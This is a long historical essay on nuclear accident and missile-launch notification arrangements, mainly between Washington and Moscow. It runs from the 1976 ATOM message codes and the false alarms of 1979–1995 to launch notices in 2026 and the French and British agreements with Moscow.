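In 1976, the American and Soviet commissioners in Geneva addressed stray test missiles in a protocol on urgent notices. They signed it on 30 September, exactly five years after Rogers and Gromyko signed the Accidents Measures Agreement. One of its six standard messages is for reporting that a missile without a nuclear weapon has gone off course. The protocol took effect on 30 March 1977, so the two dates given in the Senate's 1979 hearing are probably when it was signed and when it took effect.

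### Six coded messages

The protocol's text is attached to the US Department of Defense's *Communications Between the US and USSR in Time of Crisis*, a paper written for the White House shortly before the new procedures began. Each notice consists of the code word ATOM and a number. Both governments hold the full text for each number, so an operator sends only a few characters and nobody has to translate them.

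| Message | Situation | What the recipient owes in return |
|---|---|---|
| ATOM 111 | A nuclear weapon may have detonated or may do so, with a risk of war | Such information as it thinks necessary |
| ATOM 222 | A warning system has detected unidentified objects, with a risk of war | An urgent reply |
| ATOM 333 | Someone or something is interfering with a warning system, with a risk of war | An urgent reply |
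| ATOM 444 | A missile without a nuclear weapon has gone astray | Such information as it thinks necessary |
| ATOM 555 | An unexplained nuclear incident has occurred, and the sender might misread the recipient's actions | An urgent reply |
| ATOM 666 | An unexplained nuclear incident has occurred, and the recipient might misread the sender's actions | Such information as it thinks necessary |

The duty to reply was new, as Article 3 does not include one. ATOM 444 would have suited a Soviet test missile heading for Alaska, but the launching government still decides whether the other side could misread the flight and whether to send a notice.

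The codes saved typing and translation, but the President still had to approve each message. The Pentagon thought that two or three sentences, approved during an emergency conference call, could reach Moscow within five minutes. That was fast for diplomacy, but one American warning system of the late 1960s gave only three to seven minutes' notice of a launch from a submarine off the coast, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

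The commission returned to the agreement in June 1985 with a "common understanding" that reportedly confirmed that the duty to give notice covers nuclear incidents involving terrorists or other third parties. American politicians had worried about nuclear terrorism for some time. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, describe a 1983 report by a group under Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner, which wanted the two governments to keep in close contact during any such incident. Article 2 already applied to "unauthorized" and "unexplained" incidents, which would seem to include a stolen bomb. This fits the American official's remark that the 1985 understandings broke no new ground. A bomb built by terrorists would fit less easily under Article 2, which makes the government that owns a weapon responsible for disarming it.

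It is hard to know how often the two governments used these procedures. The protocol may have been entirely secret until the Carter presidential library released it in 2013, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). The Pentagon paper describes the hotline as little used since 1967, and notes that presidents had chosen to release nothing about their messages except that year's exchanges, so there may have been notices that historians have not seen. A successful notice would also leave little trace, because nothing would happen afterwards. Gottemoeller and Zhukov face the same difficulty with the message centers that Washington and Moscow set up in 1987. They think the centers have reduced the danger of misunderstanding, but concede that little public evidence links them to the absence of accidental escalation. Failures are easier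 to document, because a government that reads about its rival's false alarm in the newspapers is likely to complain.

### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 3 October 1979 an Air Force radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, registered an object coming in from space as a submarine-launched missile, according to the National Security Archive. At four in the morning the Pentagon's command center telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. Odom told Brzezinski that the call had made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

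This alarm came close to the kind of event that Article 3 describes, because a warning system had detected a real object. The radar had misidentified the object, so it is arguable whether it was "unidentified". A message asking Moscow about it would still have fitted ATOM 222 well. But if the object had been a missile, it would have landed at about the time the message went out.

The next alarm came on 9 November 1979, when the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the US–Canadian command responsible for missile warning, was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack. Some of the simulation got onto the live display, and screens at NORAD, the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed the simulated attack. Ten fighters took off, as did the National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, although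 President Carter was not on board. NORAD officers thought almost from the start that the warning was very probably false. Eight minutes after the screens had shown 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching, NORAD concluded that no attack was under way, according to the National Security Archive.

Test software had reached the live display in a way that nobody could explain, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the failure could not be reproduced. Press reports misleadingly blamed someone for loading the wrong training tape. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing but had not received the money.

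Moscow almost certainly learned of the alarm from these reports, though Soviet intelligence may already have noticed the American alert. Defense officials had told reporters that the alarm was "deemed insufficiently urgent to warrant notifying top Government or military officials" (NTI, *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack*, 1979). The statement was presumably meant to calm American readers, but it alarmed Leonid Brezhnev, who took it to mean that American forces had gone on alert against his country without their leaders knowing.

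On 14 November Brezhnev sent Carter a secret message through Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador. He called the false alert "fraught with a tremendous danger" and wrote that there should be no errors in such matters. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet policy, thought Brezhnev had a point. Shulman wrote that false alerts were not rare and that officials' complacency in handling them disturbed him.

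The Pentagon and Brzezinski took charge of the reply, which called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that American forces were under reliable control. Shulman considered the draft "gratuitously insulting", but Secretary of State Cyrus Vance had approved it by accident and did not want to reopen the matter. On 28 November the State Department sent a briefing to the NATO allies, who were debating whether to accept new American nuclear missiles in Western Europe. The briefing mistakenly attributed the fighters' takeoff to an earlier alert that had not happened. A fairly junior American official gave the Soviet embassy the reply on 4 December, twenty days after Brezhnev's complaint. Moscow answered later that month that the reply was unsatisfactory and that Soviet concern had been "profound and natural".

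Washington was no quicker to volunteer information the following year. NORAD's computers routinely sent messages reporting zero missiles launched. On 3 June 1980 a faulty 46-cent chip apparently replaced some of the zeros with twos, and the Strategic Air Command received warnings of two and then 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. The emergency airborne command post taxied into position but stayed on the ground. Commanders halted the response because satellites and radars showed nothing unusual. In the Pacific, another airborne command post took off after officers had already established that the warning was false, and stayed up for several hours.

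NORAD then ran its computers for three days to find the fault, and the false numbers came back on the afternoon of 6 June. The response was smaller this time. According to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), some crews started their engines, but the emergency command post did not move, and officers did not need to convene a missile threat conference. A minor false alert on 28 May had preceded both alarms.

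Brzezinski's telephone call may also date from June 1980. Robert Gates, who had worked on Brzezinski's staff, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to report 2,200. Brzezinski was about to telephone Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems had seen no launches. He had not woken his wife, because he thought everyone would be dead in half an hour. The National Security Archive's 2012 account follows Gates in dating this to 9 November 1979, but Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980. The later date seems more likely. Odom wrote at the time that he had listened to the 3 June conference call during the night and found it "eerie", and a chip that turned zeros into twos could easily have produced a figure of 2,200. Gates also blamed exercise tapes, so he may have combined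 the two alarms. If the call came in June, the officials who said in November that nobody had told the country's leaders may have been right.

As before, the Soviet side had to ask about the June alarms. Gromyko raised them with the American ambassador in Moscow, and Dobrynin asked Secretary of State Edmund Muskie about them on 16 June. Muskie replied that false signals would not create a danger of war because people would have to judge them first.

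Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, made the same argument to Carter. According to a memo quoted by Time, he said that another malfunction might someday cause another false alert, but that there was "no chance" of anyone taking an irretrievable step because of ambiguous computer information. Brown was too confident. The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that officers might have launched bombers, or done worse, if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious political crisis. Engineers could not get the suspect chip to fail again, and Carter marked this detail with an exclamation point.

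The false alarms led to better safeguards. NORAD got a separate computer for testing, and the warning centers set up a permanent voice link. New rules required NORAD's commander to determine that the country was under attack before forces went beyond basic precautions. Article 1 of the 1971 agreement asks each government to make improvements of this kind, but nothing in the published documents indicates that the agreement prompted Washington to make these.

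### Why a government might keep a false alarm to itself

The false alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 came from the American computers that passed on or displayed warning information. The satellites and radars had detected no attack, and nobody was interfering with them, so on a literal reading Article 3 did not apply.

A broader reading would treat anything the warning system reported as a detection. This reading has some appeal because an officer who sees missiles on a screen cannot tell at first whether they are real or a computer error. Even then, the duty to notify would have lasted only until NORAD recognized the mistake. After that, the alarm could create a risk of war only if Soviet forces were reacting to the American alert.

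Article 5 fits better, if a false warning counts as an "unexplained nuclear incident", because the Soviet Union could have misread American bombers starting their engines. Washington could have sent an ATOM 666 message to explain the engine starts. But a government sends that message only when it considers a notice warranted, so Washington could stay silent without clearly breaking the agreement.

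A country has good reasons to say nothing during an alarm. A message could tip off a real attacker or, if the alarm is false, may reveal that the country's warning computers are not working. It also draws attention to the bombers, and the other side may put its own forces on alert in response. When reporters asked about this danger in June 1980, an unnamed American defense official said only that he hoped the Soviet Union had safeguards as good as his own country's.

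Once an alarm is over, the reasons for not notifying the other side are mostly political. In November 1979, State Department officials did not want to give Moscow anything to use against the United States, and they worried that seeming too casual about the alarm would make the allies nervous. Silence prevented neither problem, because newspapers reported the alarm within days. Washington could have sent a short factual notice on 9 November telling Moscow who was in control of American forces, which Brezhnev wanted to know. The notice would have revealed little that Moscow did not soon read in the press.

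### The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983

Brezhnev's own forces had made similar errors. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, describes a false alarm on 13 January 1978, when a senior party official visited a radar site in the Soviet Far East. To show off the system, the site's commander ran its combat computer in training mode without telling headquarters. The computer displayed a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached the General Staff. Officers at the early-warning army's command center canceled it about seven minutes before the simulated missiles would have landed. In March 1979, eight months before Brezhnev told Carter that there should be no errors, Soviet computers classified the path of an American missile used for calibration as a real attack.

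The best-known Soviet alarm came on the night of 26 September 1983, at a command center south of Moscow that received data from the country's early-warning satellites. The military had accepted the satellite system for service only nine months before. A computer first reported one missile launch from the United States. A few minutes later it reported several more and issued a "missile attack" warning, which passed automatically up the chain of command. The crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong, but the picture from the satellite's sensors did not confirm the launches. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported that the alarm was false.

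Petrov is usually credited with averting a nuclear war, but Podvig thinks the danger has been "somewhat exaggerated". The Brookings Institution's *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* says that Petrov saw signs of five missiles, reasoned that a real American attack would be much larger, and single-handedly chose not to recommend retaliation. Podvig agrees that he judged correctly. However, alarms reached the General Staff fairly regularly, and there is no evidence that officers there were preparing to act on this one. If Soviet leaders had believed it, at that stage they would at most have issued a preliminary command, which opened the channels for a launch order without giving one. They would normally have waited to give the order until nuclear weapons exploded on Soviet territory.

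Podvig's account is more convincing because it follows the alarm through the procedures that officers would have used, but it depends on a patchy record of memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September, and relations with Washington were very tense when the alarm came.

Soviet officers were used to doubting their equipment. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent about thirty missile command centers an order to go on combat alert. Only one obeyed, and the others recognized the mistake.

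Article 3 comes closer to covering this alarm than to covering the American computer faults, because the satellite had detected something real. A Soviet commission reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting; according to the Brookings account, the cause was sunlight reflecting off clouds. But sunlight is not obviously an "object". Petrov's report also ended the alarm quickly, which removed most of the risk of war.

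There is no known Soviet notice to Washington about the alarm, and the earliest account that Podvig cites appeared in a Russian military journal in 1993. The United States had no obvious way to detect the alarm independently, since the missiles existed only in Soviet computers and Soviet forces launched nothing in response. Moscow also had a strong military reason to keep quiet. American planners would have learned from a truthful notice that the new satellites could register sunlight as missiles, and a rival that knew this might hope that Soviet officers would dismiss a real warning.

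### Missile explosions in Kamchatka and Arkansas

Most false alarms were over in minutes. Accidents with missiles could leave much more time to send a message, though the need for one was less obvious. In September 1977, a Soviet submarine was loading a nuclear-armed missile at Vilyuchinsk, on the Kamchatka Peninsula, when human error damaged the missile's fuel tanks. According to Podvig, the missile caught fire and exploded, and the warhead landed in the water. The Soviet navy recovered the warhead undamaged.

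Three years later a similar accident happened at an American base near Damascus, Arkansas. On the evening of 18 September 1980 an airman working on a Titan II missile dropped a heavy wrench socket, which fell down the silo and punctured a fuel tank. Air Force crews spent more than eight hours trying to decide how to deal with the leak, and at about three the next morning the missile blew up. The explosion killed one airman, injured more than twenty other people and threw the missile's nine-megaton warhead out of the silo. The warhead did not detonate, and Air Force officials would not confirm to reporters that the missile had carried one.

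Article 2 might have applied at Damascus. A missile with a nuclear warhead was in danger of exploding, so the accident was one "involving a possible detonation", at least until experts could rule one out. It is less clear that the accident could have created a risk of nuclear war, as Article 2 also required. A single nuclear explosion in Arkansas would not have looked much like the start of an American attack, and the American president would soon have learned that the missile had exploded in its own silo. But if the warhead had gone off, a notice would have been urgent for both sides, because the US government would have had to establish quickly that the explosion was an accident, and the Soviet government would have had good reason to worry about what the Americans believed.

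There seems to be no public record of the United States notifying Moscow about the Damascus explosion. Soviet officials could read about it in the American press, as they had with NORAD's false alarms. American officials would have had much more trouble learning about Vilyuchinsk, because the Soviet government did not normally announce such accidents.

### K-219

The Soviet government behaved differently after an accident on the nuclear-powered submarine K-219 in October 1986. The submarine was on patrol several hundred miles from Bermuda with 16 ballistic missiles and about 30 nuclear warheads. On 3 October missile fuel leaked inside a launch tube and caused an explosion. The blast and fire killed three men, and a fourth, Sergey Preminin, was trapped in the reactor compartment after helping to shut down the reactors by hand. A Soviet merchant ship tried to tow the submarine, but the line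 broke, and K-219 sank on 6 October.

Moscow told Washington about the accident while the submarine was still afloat. According to the National Security Archive (2016), the Soviet side informed the Americans immediately, on 3 October. Reagan's *Diary Entry* (1986) records a call on 4 October about a message from the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* (1986) reported that the message arrived two hours before the Soviet news agency TASS announced the fire, which the newspaper also dated to 4 October. So the news probably took about a day to reach the President.

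In his message, Gorbachev said there was no danger of a nuclear explosion, an accidental missile launch or radioactive contamination. If Moscow was sure there was no risk of a nuclear explosion, Article 2 arguably did not require it to send a notice, but an American president would have wanted these assurances. Reagan thanked Gorbachev and offered help. The Americans also told Moscow that their aircraft would be in the area, which was useful because Soviet crews might otherwise have taken the planes for a threat.

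The 1971 agreement was probably not the reason for the message. The Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, discussed the submarine on 6 October, but the agreement does not come up in the record (Politburo of the CC CPSU, 1986). The agreement had been in force for fifteen years, yet this was the first accident of its kind that Moscow had officially confirmed. Gorbachev had other motives. He was due to meet Reagan in Iceland on 11 October, and in April his government had damaged its reputation by concealing the Chernobyl nuclear disaster. Reagan wrote in his diary, "Seems Chernobyl had an effect."

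Moscow also had little chance of keeping the accident secret, because the submarine was burning on the surface not far from the American coast and American forces watched the crew leave it. By sending a message first, Moscow could explain what the Americans were seeing.

Gorbachev told the Politburo that the quick notice had worked, and proposed sending the Americans another one about the sinking. His colleagues worried that the United States might raise the wreck, as it had raised part of another Soviet submarine some years earlier. They also discussed how much to say about radiation. Admiral Vladimir Chernavin, the head of the navy, told them that the conventional explosive in the warheads might go off and scatter plutonium, and that corrosion would eventually release radioactivity, though it would not reach the surface. Gorbachev at first suggested mentioning possible contamination deep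 in the ocean, but by the end of the meeting he wanted the message to say there was no threat of contamination.

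## Advance notice of missile launches and the 1995 Norwegian rocket

A missile test is easier to announce than an accident like the one aboard K-219, because the government planning it knows when and where it will happen. Article 4 of the 1971 agreement required advance notice of some launches, but it didn't specify how far ahead notice had to be given or what it had to include. It took the two countries until 1988 to close most of these gaps.

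### The 1988 launch agreement

In the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, the two governments promised to warn ships and aircraft before doing anything hazardous on or over the high seas, which included testing missiles that would come down in the ocean. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) puts the required notice at three to five days. But the warning only had to mark out an area to avoid and did not have to mention a missile, so a radar officer could not tell from it whether to expect a missile or gunnery practice.

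The SALT II treaty of 1979 would also have required the two countries to announce some launches of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). According to the U.S. Department of State, it exempted single launches that stayed within national territory and did not cover submarine-launched missiles. The United States never ratified it. In 1982 President Reagan proposed notice of all test launches of long-range missiles, whatever their direction, but the Soviet Union refused to discuss this separately from a full treaty on strategic weapons. The United States had taken a similar position in 1970, when it held back the accident measures for the sake of a larger deal.

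Both sides then drafted launch-notice rules for that treaty, known as START. In May 1988, with a summit in Moscow approaching and START unfinished, Washington suggested turning the rules into a separate agreement. According to the White House's *Statement by Assistant to the President for Press Relations Fitzwater*, Soviet negotiators accepted the idea on a Sunday and handed over a draft very similar to the American one, and the foreign ministers signed the agreement that Tuesday, 31 May.

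The agreement covers every launch of an ICBM or a submarine-launched ballistic missile, in any direction, including tests that begin and end inside one country. The launching government must give at least 24 hours' notice of the planned date, the launch area and the area where the payload will land. It sends the notice through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, the message centers the two governments had agreed to set up the year before. A notice is valid for four days from the date it gives, so a government that postpones a test by a day or two does not have to send another. Governments also do not have to report cancellations.

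Article 4 would not have covered a Soviet test from Kazakhstan to Kamchatka, but the 1988 agreement would have. Under the 1988 agreement, officials also no longer had to decide whether a missile was flying "in the direction of" the other country.

The notice still does not have to give the hour of the launch or the type of missile, and the government can draw the impact area as large as it likes. For a launch from a submarine, it need only name a sea, a bay or one quarter of an ocean, which is too large an area to help anyone hunting for the submarine. START, which the two countries signed in 1991, required the notice to include the type of missile and extended it to long-range missiles used to carry objects into the upper atmosphere or space.

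### Why governments send the notices

Alberque and colleagues found no reported disruption of the 1988 agreement since it took effect, and they attribute this durability to its modest, clearly defined terms. It probably helped at least as much that governments schedule missile tests well in advance and for a definite time, which leaves little room to argue about when the duty to notify begins or whether a launch is serious enough to report.

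The other side will also detect the launch, whether or not it is announced, because satellites pick up the heat of the engines and radars track the missile. A government that keeps quiet therefore hides very little, and it risks a nervous officer abroad mistaking the test for an attack. Giving notice reveals the date and the launch and impact areas, most of which the rival would have worked out from the flight.

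Independent detection also makes cheating hard. If an American satellite sees a long-range Russian missile that Russia did not announce, the United States knows at once that Russia has broken its promise. There is no such check on an accident at a remote base or on an AI developer's test inside a data center, which no satellite would see.

A notice cannot prove that a launch is harmless, because an attacker could announce a test and then fire a live missile. But it tells officers where the missile should come down, so they can check its flight against the notice. If a missile announced for Kamchatka kept going towards Seattle, the notice would not reassure them.

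Advance notice can prevent a false alarm only if it reaches the radar operators. The 1988 agreement does not require the receiving government to pass the notice on to them. The 1963 hotline memorandum required each side to deliver messages promptly to its leader, but radar operators are usually the first who have to identify an object.

### The Norwegian rocket

On 21 December 1994 Norway's Foreign Ministry sent a note to the heads of all foreign missions in Oslo, announcing that scientists would launch three rockets from the Andøya range, on Norway's northern coast, between 15 January and 10 February. Two were small weather rockets. The third was a Black Brant XII, a four-stage rocket for a Norwegian and American study of the northern lights. The ministry gave the coordinates of the areas where each stage would fall and asked the diplomats to inform their national authorities.

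Norway had given more than a month's notice of the launch. Neither the 1971 agreement nor the 1988 one covered it, because Norway had signed neither and the vehicle was a research rocket, not a strategic missile.

The note was a poor warning for a missile-defence officer, though. The rocket might launch on any of 27 days, between five in the morning and noon. The ministry addressed the safety details to "seagoing traffic" and did not mention how high the rocket would fly, or that it was much bigger than anything scientists had launched from Andøya before. It also told the diplomats that no reply was necessary, so the Norwegians had no reason to worry when Moscow did not answer.

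It is still unclear what happened to the message. The usual explanation is that it was lost in the Russian bureaucracy before it reached the military. But Russian officials may have registered it properly without noticing that this rocket was different. After more than 600 launches from Andøya, another letter about scientific rockets must have looked routine. If the message was registered, the warning crews could have known that a launch was due and still been unprepared for the one they saw.

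When the Black Brant went up on 25 January 1995, officers at the Olenegorsk radar station in north-western Russia detected what looked like a four-stage missile rising off the Norwegian coast. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022), the officers could not identify it immediately, but its altitude and the distance it covered seemed to match a Trident II, the missile carried by American submarines. The rocket climbed to 1,453 kilometers. According to a short history by the US European Command (EUCOM), its path crossed the corridor American land-based missiles would take from North Dakota to Moscow.

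Russian nuclear forces went on alert, and aides brought President Boris Yeltsin the briefcase that lets a Russian president take part in a decision to use nuclear weapons. The defence minister, Pavel Grachev, and the chief of the General Staff, Mikhail Kolesnikov, had their own briefcases, and the three men activated them to assess what the radar had found. One possibility was that a single missile had been fired first to prepare the way for a larger attack, but nobody ordered a launch.

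EUCOM describes the episode as a few minutes of nuclear tension, while McKevitt (2026), in *'Somebody perhaps decided to test us'*, puts it at just over an hour. The rocket flew for only about twenty minutes, so the longer figure can hardly be how long officers thought a missile might be heading for Russia. It may include the confusion afterwards.

### How dangerous was it?

Accounts of the rocket launch differ more about the danger than about the facts. Smithsonian magazine's *When Russian Radar Mistook a Norwegian Scientific Rocket for a U.S. Missile* claims in the rest of its headline that the world "narrowly avoided nuclear war". The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nuclear Close Calls* (2018) is milder, and describes Russian officials as having "briefly" misinterpreted the launch.

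The incident can be seen as alarming because the warning reached President Yeltsin. A missile from an American submarine off Norway could hit Moscow within minutes, so he and his advisers would have had very little time to decide how to respond, and the radar track did resemble that of an American missile. The people who might have stopped the warning early, as Petrov did at his command center in 1983, had not received the advance notice of the launch that would have explained the track.

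But there are good reasons to doubt that Russia was close to launching. The rocket was heading for a point in the Arctic Ocean about 1,800 kilometers north of Andøya, well away from Moscow, and the radar crews would have seen this more clearly with every minute of tracking. There was only one rocket, and no crisis with the United States to make an attack seem likely. Opening the briefcases allowed the three men to confer, but it was not an order to launch. According to Podvig, Soviet leaders would normally have waited for nuclear explosions on their own territory before launching. If Russian practice had not changed much by 1995, this also makes an early launch less likely.

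The more cautious reading seems right to me about that morning, but it depends heavily on the political calm at the time. If the letter had gone missing during a confrontation with NATO, the officers would have seen the same radar track but had much more reason to believe it was an attack.

Article 3 of the 1971 agreement fits the rocket better than the false alarms caused by American computer faults or by sunlight in 1983, because the radar had detected a real object that nobody could identify. Moscow could have sent ATOM 222, but there seems to be no public record that it did. By the time an answer came back, the radar would probably have shown whether the rocket was a threat.

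### Later launch-notice arrangements

The rocket helped persuade Washington and Moscow to agree in 1998 to a more ambitious step, sharing information from their early warning systems. In June 2000 they signed a memorandum for a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow. Sixteen Americans and nineteen Russians would have staffed it around the clock, exchanging data on launches detected by their countries' satellites and radars, including some launches by other countries. A Russian officer puzzled by a rocket from Norway could have asked an American in the same building what the American satellites showed.

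The two governments never opened the center. They argued over funding, taxes and liability for accidents, and a companion agreement on launch notices failed because Russia objected to American missile defence. Alberque and colleagues conclude that broad, intrusive systems tend to fail where modest ones last. The center's history fits that conclusion, although the dispute over missile defence might have stopped a smaller project too.

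Other launch-notice arrangements did take effect, including one between India and Pakistan. Another is the Hague Code of Conduct of 2002, a political commitment to limit the spread of ballistic missiles. It is open to all countries, and 145 now take part, but China does not. Russia has had a launch-notice agreement with China since 2009. It wanted one because most Chinese tests of intercontinental missiles flew north or north-east, towards Russian territory.

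| Arrangement | Launches covered | Minimum notice | What the notice must contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 agreement, Article 4 | Missiles leaving national territory towards the other country | None stated | Nothing specified |
| 1988 US–Soviet agreement | All ICBMs and submarine-launched ballistic missiles | 24 hours | Date, launch area, impact area |
| 2002 Hague Code | Ballistic missiles and space launch vehicles | None stated | General class of missile or rocket, time window, launch area, direction |
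| 2009 Russia–China agreement | Ballistic missiles with a range over 2,000 km fired in listed directions; space launches | 24 hours | Category, date, time and launch area; impact area for missiles, direction for space launches |

The Russia–China agreement also requires a second notice within 48 hours after a launch. An unusual escape clause let each side skip the advance notice for one launch during the first five years and now lets each side skip it for two launches a year. In 2020 the two governments extended the agreement to December 2030.

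Compliance with the Hague Code has been less consistent than with the 1988 agreement. Russia began sending notices under the code in 2004 and stopped in 2008, complaining among other things that the United States was not sending any. The United States started in 2010, partly to bring Russia back. Subscribers keep the notices confidential, so outsiders cannot easily tell who complies now.

### Launch notices in 2026

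New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. That day a Russian military analyst, quoted in TASS's *Russia, US should maintain exchange of ICBM launch notifications*, urged the two countries to keep notifying each other of launches, which he described as a practice under New START. But the 1988 agreement, which has no end date and did not depend on New START, also requires these notices. After suspending New START in 2023, Russia said it was still sending them. In 2024 it notified Washington before firing its new Oreshnik missile at Ukraine.

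The notices very probably continue. RT's *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (August 2026), a report on a Russian Foreign Ministry statement, described Russia as passing them to the United States on a reciprocal basis. American officials have published no direct confirmation, but in July one official criticized China for falling short of standards that "all other P5 nuclear weapon states" had adopted. The P5, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, include Russia.

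The American official was complaining about China's second long-range missile test into the Pacific in two years. Before 2024, China had not fired an ICBM over the Pacific since 1980. It had aimed its long-distance tests at targets in western China, often without telling anyone. On 25 September 2024, it fired an ICBM with a dummy warhead, which flew more than 11,000 kilometers and landed in the Pacific. The Pentagon confirmed that it had received "some advance notice" and called this a good thing, according to Mothership's *US confirms China gave advance notice of ICBM test fire* (2024).

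Rodgers, Lin and Li (2026), in *China’s SLBM Test Underscores the Importance of a Ballistic Missile Launch Notification*, write that China gave the United States, Japan, Australia, New Zealand and France less than 24 hours' notice of the 2024 test. Japan's government said at the time that it had received none (Taipei Times, 2024). Perhaps Beijing sent Tokyo only a navigation warning, and the two sides might disagree about whether that counts as notice.

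On 6 July 2026 China fired a missile from a submarine in the South China Sea to a target area in the South Pacific. It gave Australia about 23 hours' notice but gave the United States and Japan only a few hours. A State Department official told Reuters that the notice also lacked detail (Martina, 2026, *US criticizes China for short notice ahead of missile test*). A spokesman for China's defence ministry presented the notice as proof of good conduct (Xinhua, 2026, *China's advance notification of submarine missile launch test shows openness, transparency*).

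China had no duty to give these governments any notice beyond the usual warnings to ships and aircraft. It did so anyway, which suggests that a launch's visibility can encourage a state to give notice even without an agreement, since everyone with a stake in the Pacific was going to learn of this one. The short notice to Washington may reflect the main drawback of announcing a test, which is that it gives others time to prepare to observe it. Alberque and colleagues suggest Beijing fears that American intelligence could use a day's warning to move ships and aircraft into position. A few hours' notice is enough to prevent a false alarm if the message gets through quickly, but leaves much less time to prepare.

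In August the United States and 40 other governments asked all countries that launch long-range missiles or space rockets to give at least 24 hours' notice. Their *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (Finnish Foreign Ministry, 2026) also asks for the general class of missile, the time window, the launch area and the direction. Rodgers and colleagues treat 24 hours as an existing rule of the Hague Code, but Liang points out in *China Tests Submarine-Launched Missile in Pacific* (2026) that the Code sets no such limit, although its members have privately recommended one. Russia's Foreign Ministry dismissed the appeal as legally unsound and said it was meant for countries without a notice arrangement with Washington.

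China still has no such arrangement. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the results of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September. They include the AI incident channel and a planned military memorandum on crisis communication, but not notice of missile launches.

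## Copies between other nuclear powers, 1976–2026

France was the first country to copy the 1971 agreement, exchanging letters with the Soviet Union in July 1976 that promised notice of nuclear accidents. Britain signed its own agreement with Moscow in October 1977. India and Pakistan later signed two separate agreements, one on missile tests in 2005 and one on nuclear weapons accidents in 2007. All four agreements covered less than the original. When an Indian missile accidentally landed in Pakistan in March 2022, neither of the India–Pakistan agreements applied.

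### France and Britain

SIPRI's *World Armaments and Disarmament* (1977) reprints the letters that Andrei Gromyko and the French foreign minister, Jean Sauvagnargues, exchanged on 16 July 1976. Three of their five points closely follow the 1971 text: each government maintains its own safeguards, tries to avoid being misread after an unexplained nuclear incident, and sends urgent messages over the direct line between the Élysée Palace and the Kremlin.

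The duty to give notice changed more. The test in the French letters is whether an incident could lead to the explosion of "one of their nuclear weapons" and might seem likely to harm the other country, rather than whether it creates a risk of nuclear war. This is probably easier to apply, because a government can estimate where fallout would drift more reliably than it can guess how nervous its rival is.

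But the new test leaves gaps. Neither government would have to report a bomb of unknown origin, because it is not one of theirs. The letters also promise safeguards against unauthorized use but don't mention such use in the duty to notify, which covers an "accidental occurrence or any other unexplained incident". If thieves stole a French warhead and France knew who had it, French officials could argue that the theft was neither accidental nor unexplained.

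The letters omit the 1971 agreement's duties to warn of objects detected by early warning systems, to announce launches, and to make a stray weapon safe. The first two would have required little of France, which had little or no missile-warning network of its own in 1976 and tested its missiles westward over the Atlantic, away from the Soviet Union. It is less clear why the negotiators dropped the third.

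France and Britain were much weaker than the Soviet Union, which had made other nuclear agreements difficult. Zubenko (2025) recounts in *Beyond the Bilateral* that Moscow repeatedly tried to have British and French weapons counted in its arms talks with Washington. Britain and France refused because their arsenals were small (Britain's submarine force had four boats with 16 missiles each) and they did not want limits that might tie them to American war plans.

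Accident notices avoided that argument, because a country with a few dozen missiles can have an accident as easily as one with thousands, and promising to report accidents doesn't require it to give up any missiles. The letters also say the initiative is in keeping with the "special responsibilities" of both countries as nuclear powers. This wording put France on an equal footing with the Soviet Union. France had built its bomb partly to gain political weight in a world dominated by two superpowers, so the recognition may have mattered to Paris as much as the notices did. Within three weeks the two governments had sent the letters to the president of the UN Security Council, according to the United Nations' *Letter dated 2 August 1976* (1976).

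Britain took longer. In July 1976, the Labour MP Frank Allaun asked whether London would propose a similar agreement, and a Foreign Office minister replied that the government would study the French one first, according to Hansard (1976), the official record of Parliament. Allaun later asked why the government was still thinking about it after six months. The defence secretary, Fred Mulley, answered that the matter required "the fullest consideration by all those concerned" (Hansard, *Nuclear Weapons East West Agreement*). He may have been thinking of the Americans, who had supplied Britain's missiles.

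Britain already had a hotline to Moscow, set up under an agreement of August 1967. A defence minister told Parliament in 1984 that Britain could use it after any incident that could be misinterpreted, and that the 1977 agreement "further clarified" the arrangements with the Soviet Union (Hansard (1984)). Britain could therefore have reported an accident without the 1977 agreement, but the agreement gave the Soviet government a reason to expect such a call.

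Britain and the Soviet Union replaced the teleprinters on their direct line with an encrypted fax link under the 1987 *Agreement on the Improvement of the Direct Communications Link*, which cites the 1977 agreement among its reasons. In February 2011 Britain and Russia signed an agreement on a direct encrypted communications system.

Neither the French nor the British agreement appears to have ended, but it is uncertain how well they would work now. Zubenko writes that re-establishing military contacts and notification systems between Russia and the two countries depends on resolving the conflict in Ukraine. That suggests some of these systems have stopped working, though Zubenko does not say whether accident notices are among them.

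### India and Pakistan

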